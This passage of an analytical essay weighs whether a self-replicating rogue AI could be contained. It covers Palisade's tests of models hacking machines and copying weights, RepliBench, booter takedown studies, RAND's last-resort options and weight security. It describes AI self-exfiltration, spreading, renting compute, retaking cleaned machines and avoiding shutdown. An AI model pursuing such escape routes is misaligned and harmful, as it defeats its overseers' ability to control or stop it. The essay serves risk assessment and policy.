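The most direct evidence on copying comes from *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI safety organisation Palisade Research. Palisade placed models on a network with vulnerable machines. To succeed, an agent had to find and exploit a flaw in a web application, extract login details, and set up a working copy of a model on the compromised machine, along with its instructions and the software that let it act as an agent. The tests covered four kinds of flaw.

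Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts to copy the weights of Qwen, a family of openly released models, and GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33%. The older Opus 4 succeeded in 6%, and GPT-5 in none. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were not copying their own weights, but Qwen models could copy themselves. The larger one succeeded in 6–19% of attempts, while a smaller and newer one succeeded in 33% and needed only a single A100, a data-centre chip. Air and colleagues also report that a successful copy could attack another machine and repeat the process.

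At a 33% success rate, a copy needs three attempts on average to make another, and at 6% it needs about 17. But those rates come from attacks on machines that could run the model. If only one vulnerable machine in 1,000 had a suitable chip, and the AI couldn't tell which from outside, it would have to attack about 3,000 machines for each new copy, even at the higher rate.

Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, doubts that the results would carry over to a well-run company. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, he compares the test environments to "soft jelly" and notes that the researchers had planted the flaws. He adds that sending 100 gigabytes across a company network for every new copy would be very easy to notice. Each transfer would take at least 13 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. AISI's team noticed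 its own incident through unusual transfers, which supports his point, although nobody may be monitoring a neglected server.

Palisade's experiment measured how often models could make a copy, not how long the copy would last once somebody was looking for it. It therefore only partly supports the claim of its director, Jeffrey Ladish, who told the Guardian that AI was rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue system.

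Growth also slows as suitable machines fill up. When copies already occupy half of the machines they could use, an AI that picks among them at random will find that half of its successful attacks hit machines it already occupies. If the number of copies then grows by 50% per period instead of 100%, removing just over a third of them each period is enough to shrink it. However, the AI can retake a machine that the defender has cleaned but not repaired. Preventing that depends on installing fixes, which was the slowest part of repair in 2026.

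An AI with money could rent machines instead of stealing them. *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families, tests whether models can obtain resources, take a copy of a model's weights, install it elsewhere and keep it running. The five models in the original study could rent cloud machines, write programs that spread themselves and take weights protected by simple security. They struggled to pass providers' identity checks and to set up copies that ran reliably. The study concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

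AISI repeated the tests on five leading models in the third quarter of 2025 and found several of the skills improving, but only in controlled, simplified environments. Those models are older than Mythos, so newer ones may well do better. AISI tests the skills separately, often with simulated banks and cloud providers, so passing every test wouldn't prove that a model could combine the skills outside the laboratory. Failing at an essential skill is still good evidence that a model can't spread by itself.

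Identity checks matter because an AI that rents chips has to keep paying for them. At an invented price of $2 an hour for a suitable chip, 1,000 single-chip copies would cost $48,000 a day. A defender who closed the AI's bank and cloud accounts could stop all the copies on rented chips without breaking into any of them, but copies on stolen machines would keep running.

The need to obtain its own weights limits a proprietary model even more. An agent can work from a hacked computer while the model runs on its developer's servers, but the developer can cut off every such agent at once. To escape that control, the AI needs its weights on hardware that the developer doesn't run. The strongest models that Air and colleagues tested didn't show that they could obtain their own weights.

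### How quickly attackers returned after takedowns

Police have tried to remove distributed attackers for years, and researchers have measured the results. The most detailed study concerns booters, websites that flood a victim's internet connection with traffic for a few dollars. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) followed two waves of seizures by working with the police and checking the services every week. American companies, including Cloudflare and the domain registrar Namecheap, helped suspend the sites' addresses and redirect visitors to a police page.

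| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Services seized | 48 | 11 |
| Services that returned | 25 (52%) | 11 (100%) |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Median time from registering a new address to reopening | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Seized addresses registered in the United States | 88% | 69% |
| Effect on attacks worldwide | fell 20–40%, for at most about six weeks | no clear change |

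Vu and colleagues used four data sources to estimate how the seizures affected attacks: two networks of decoy machines, a security company's alerts and the booters' own published totals. Their statistical model accounted for trends and seasonal patterns. Because attacks often fall around Christmas, the researchers treated the December drop as an upper bound on the seizures' effect.

The operators seem to have learned from the experience. Nine of the eleven services seized in May had already lost an address in December, and half of those nine reopened within about an hour of registering a new one. The sites that returned got 80–90% fewer visits than before, but attacks recovered, perhaps because new services replaced the old ones or customers found other methods.

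Older evidence points to similarly short effects. *Marked for Disruption* (2021) cites a study by Edwards and colleagues, which found that most takedowns of spam botnets had minimal effect after six weeks. *DDoS attacks are too easy to launch*, by the network company BENOCS, summarizes research that followed 58 booters for 122 days. It reports that takedowns sharply reduced attack traffic on the network but brought no significant relief to the victims.

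Cleaning up infected machines has had slower but possibly more lasting results. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016) examined a Dutch scheme in which internet providers deal with infected customers. The botnets in the study slowly shrank as providers cleaned machines and new infections became rarer. The Netherlands had relatively few infections per subscriber, but other countries were improving too, so it was hard to tell how much of the progress the scheme had caused.

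Even a short interruption can be useful. The Cambridge researchers argue in *Taking Down Booters* (Light Blue Touchpaper) that takedowns waste operators' time and make customers feel less safe, and are especially worthwhile in busy periods such as school holidays. Six weeks is also about the median time that organisations took in 2025 to repair flaws known to be under attack. A takedown that interrupted an AI attacker for six weeks could therefore give roughly half of them time to repair such a flaw, if they started at once.

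The comparison with AI fails in several ways, only some of which make interdiction look worse. Many booter operators left the market, and two said they were giving up. One message on an operator's channel cited the risk from police action. The threat of prison wouldn't deter an AI. An AI also has no customers, so police can't reduce demand for it as Britain's National Crime Agency once did for booters, by spending a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning that such attacks were illegal.

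However, the police took only web addresses from many of these services, and addresses are cheap to replace. Removing an AI copy from a machine with a suitable chip deprives the attacker of a scarcer resource. Rivals can also replace a booter that shuts down, but an AI with no copies left can't recover unless somebody starts it again. The booter figures are therefore better evidence that partial takedowns have temporary effects than that complete removal is impossible.

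### Last-resort measures against an AI that has spread worldwide

If an AI had copies all over the world and threatened humanity's survival, a government might consider measures that don't require knowing which machines are infected. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), RAND scientist Vermeer examined some that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice. Vermeer drew on earlier scenarios in which an AI replicates across the internet and coordinates its copies, including a threat model METR published in 2024.

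| Measure | Why it might fail | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear detonations in space, to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse | Buildings and surge protection shield equipment, and the AI may have backups | Loss of power, communications and computing, and possible nuclear retaliation |
| Shutting down the internet | There are many alternative routes, and the copies keep running | Severe disruption to finance, public safety, transport and industry |
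| Releasing programs that use up the AI's computing power | The AI may adapt and delete them | The programs may be hard to stop afterwards |
| Releasing another AI to hunt and delete the copies | Controls on the hunter may make it too weak | The hunter may itself escape control |

The pulse would be strong only over a small area. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at more than 75% of peak strength would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A metal-sided building without windows would cut the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for the start of a nuclear war. Even if they didn't, the attack would be worthwhile only if it hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight it.

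Vermeer considers three ways to shut down the internet. One is to make the largest network operators stop announcing how to reach their networks. This would require controlling most of those operators at the same time, and many are outside the United States. Another is to disable the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. This looks more feasible, because nine of the twelve organisations that run those servers are based in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day, once stored copies of the records expired. But a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly, since the names exist for people's convenience.

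Cutting physical connections would be harder to evade but harder to carry out. There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks connect and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and important groups of cables could disrupt a significant majority of traffic. Satellites, private links and connections within countries would remain. All three ways of disrupting the internet could slow copying and coordination, but people would then have to find the copies without using the internet.

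Vermeer considers AI tools relatively more promising, though highly speculative. An AI used to hunt the rogue AI could run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever machines it could find. That advantage might make up for the restrictions needed to keep the hunter under human control. The hunter would also have to enter computers belonging to people in many countries, so it would face the legal limits on police and armies unless governments had agreed on exceptions.

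Vermeer thinks none of the measures looks reliable and concludes that planning with other countries beforehand would make better responses possible. The study deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, which Vermeer expects to work better and do less damage where a government can identify the site. The results are therefore strong evidence against interdicting an AI that has already spread, but much weaker evidence against acting early, while it has few copies.

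### Keeping weights and chips out of reach beforehand

Denial means preventing the AI from getting its weights or enough computing power in the first place. Like finding every copy, it has to succeed everywhere, but there are fewer places to watch. If five developers hold dangerous models and each has a 99% chance of keeping the weights secure for a year, there is a 95% chance that all five succeed. With 500 escaped copies, a 99% chance of finding each one gives less than a 1% chance of finding them all.

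Denial has to keep working, however. If the risks are independent, the chance that none of the five loses its weights over ten years is only about 60%. Secure weights also don't prevent attacks by an AI that stays where it is. The Hugging Face agents did their damage while running on computing power supplied by OpenAI, which is also why OpenAI could stop them.

The legal position is simpler before a model escapes. A developer can switch off its own model without anyone's permission. otto.barten and Martin argue that governments could also block dangerous projects fairly easily if they had political support. They think governments lack this support, mostly because too few people are aware of the problem.

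Openly released models weaken both denial and removal. Once anyone can download a model's weights, its developer can't keep them secret or withdraw them. Removing every running copy might end one attack, but a person could start another with the same model the next day. In Air and colleagues' experiment, proprietary models also used open weights as a substitute for their own. An AI that spread this way would leave behind models weaker than itself. In these tests, Opus 4.6 planted a Qwen model in 81% of attempts, while the most successful Qwen model copied itself in 33%.

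Developers of proprietary models can still delay the spread of new abilities by protecting their weights. Open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in AISI's cyber tests, much longer than the six weeks gained from the largest booter takedown. Defenders could use the stronger closed models to find and repair flaws during those months, but the delay helps only if they install the repairs before an open model catches up.

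Controls on computing power still work against open models, because anyone who downloads the weights still needs a chip to run them. But a government that watched only large clusters might miss the smaller Qwen model running on one A100 in a university laboratory.
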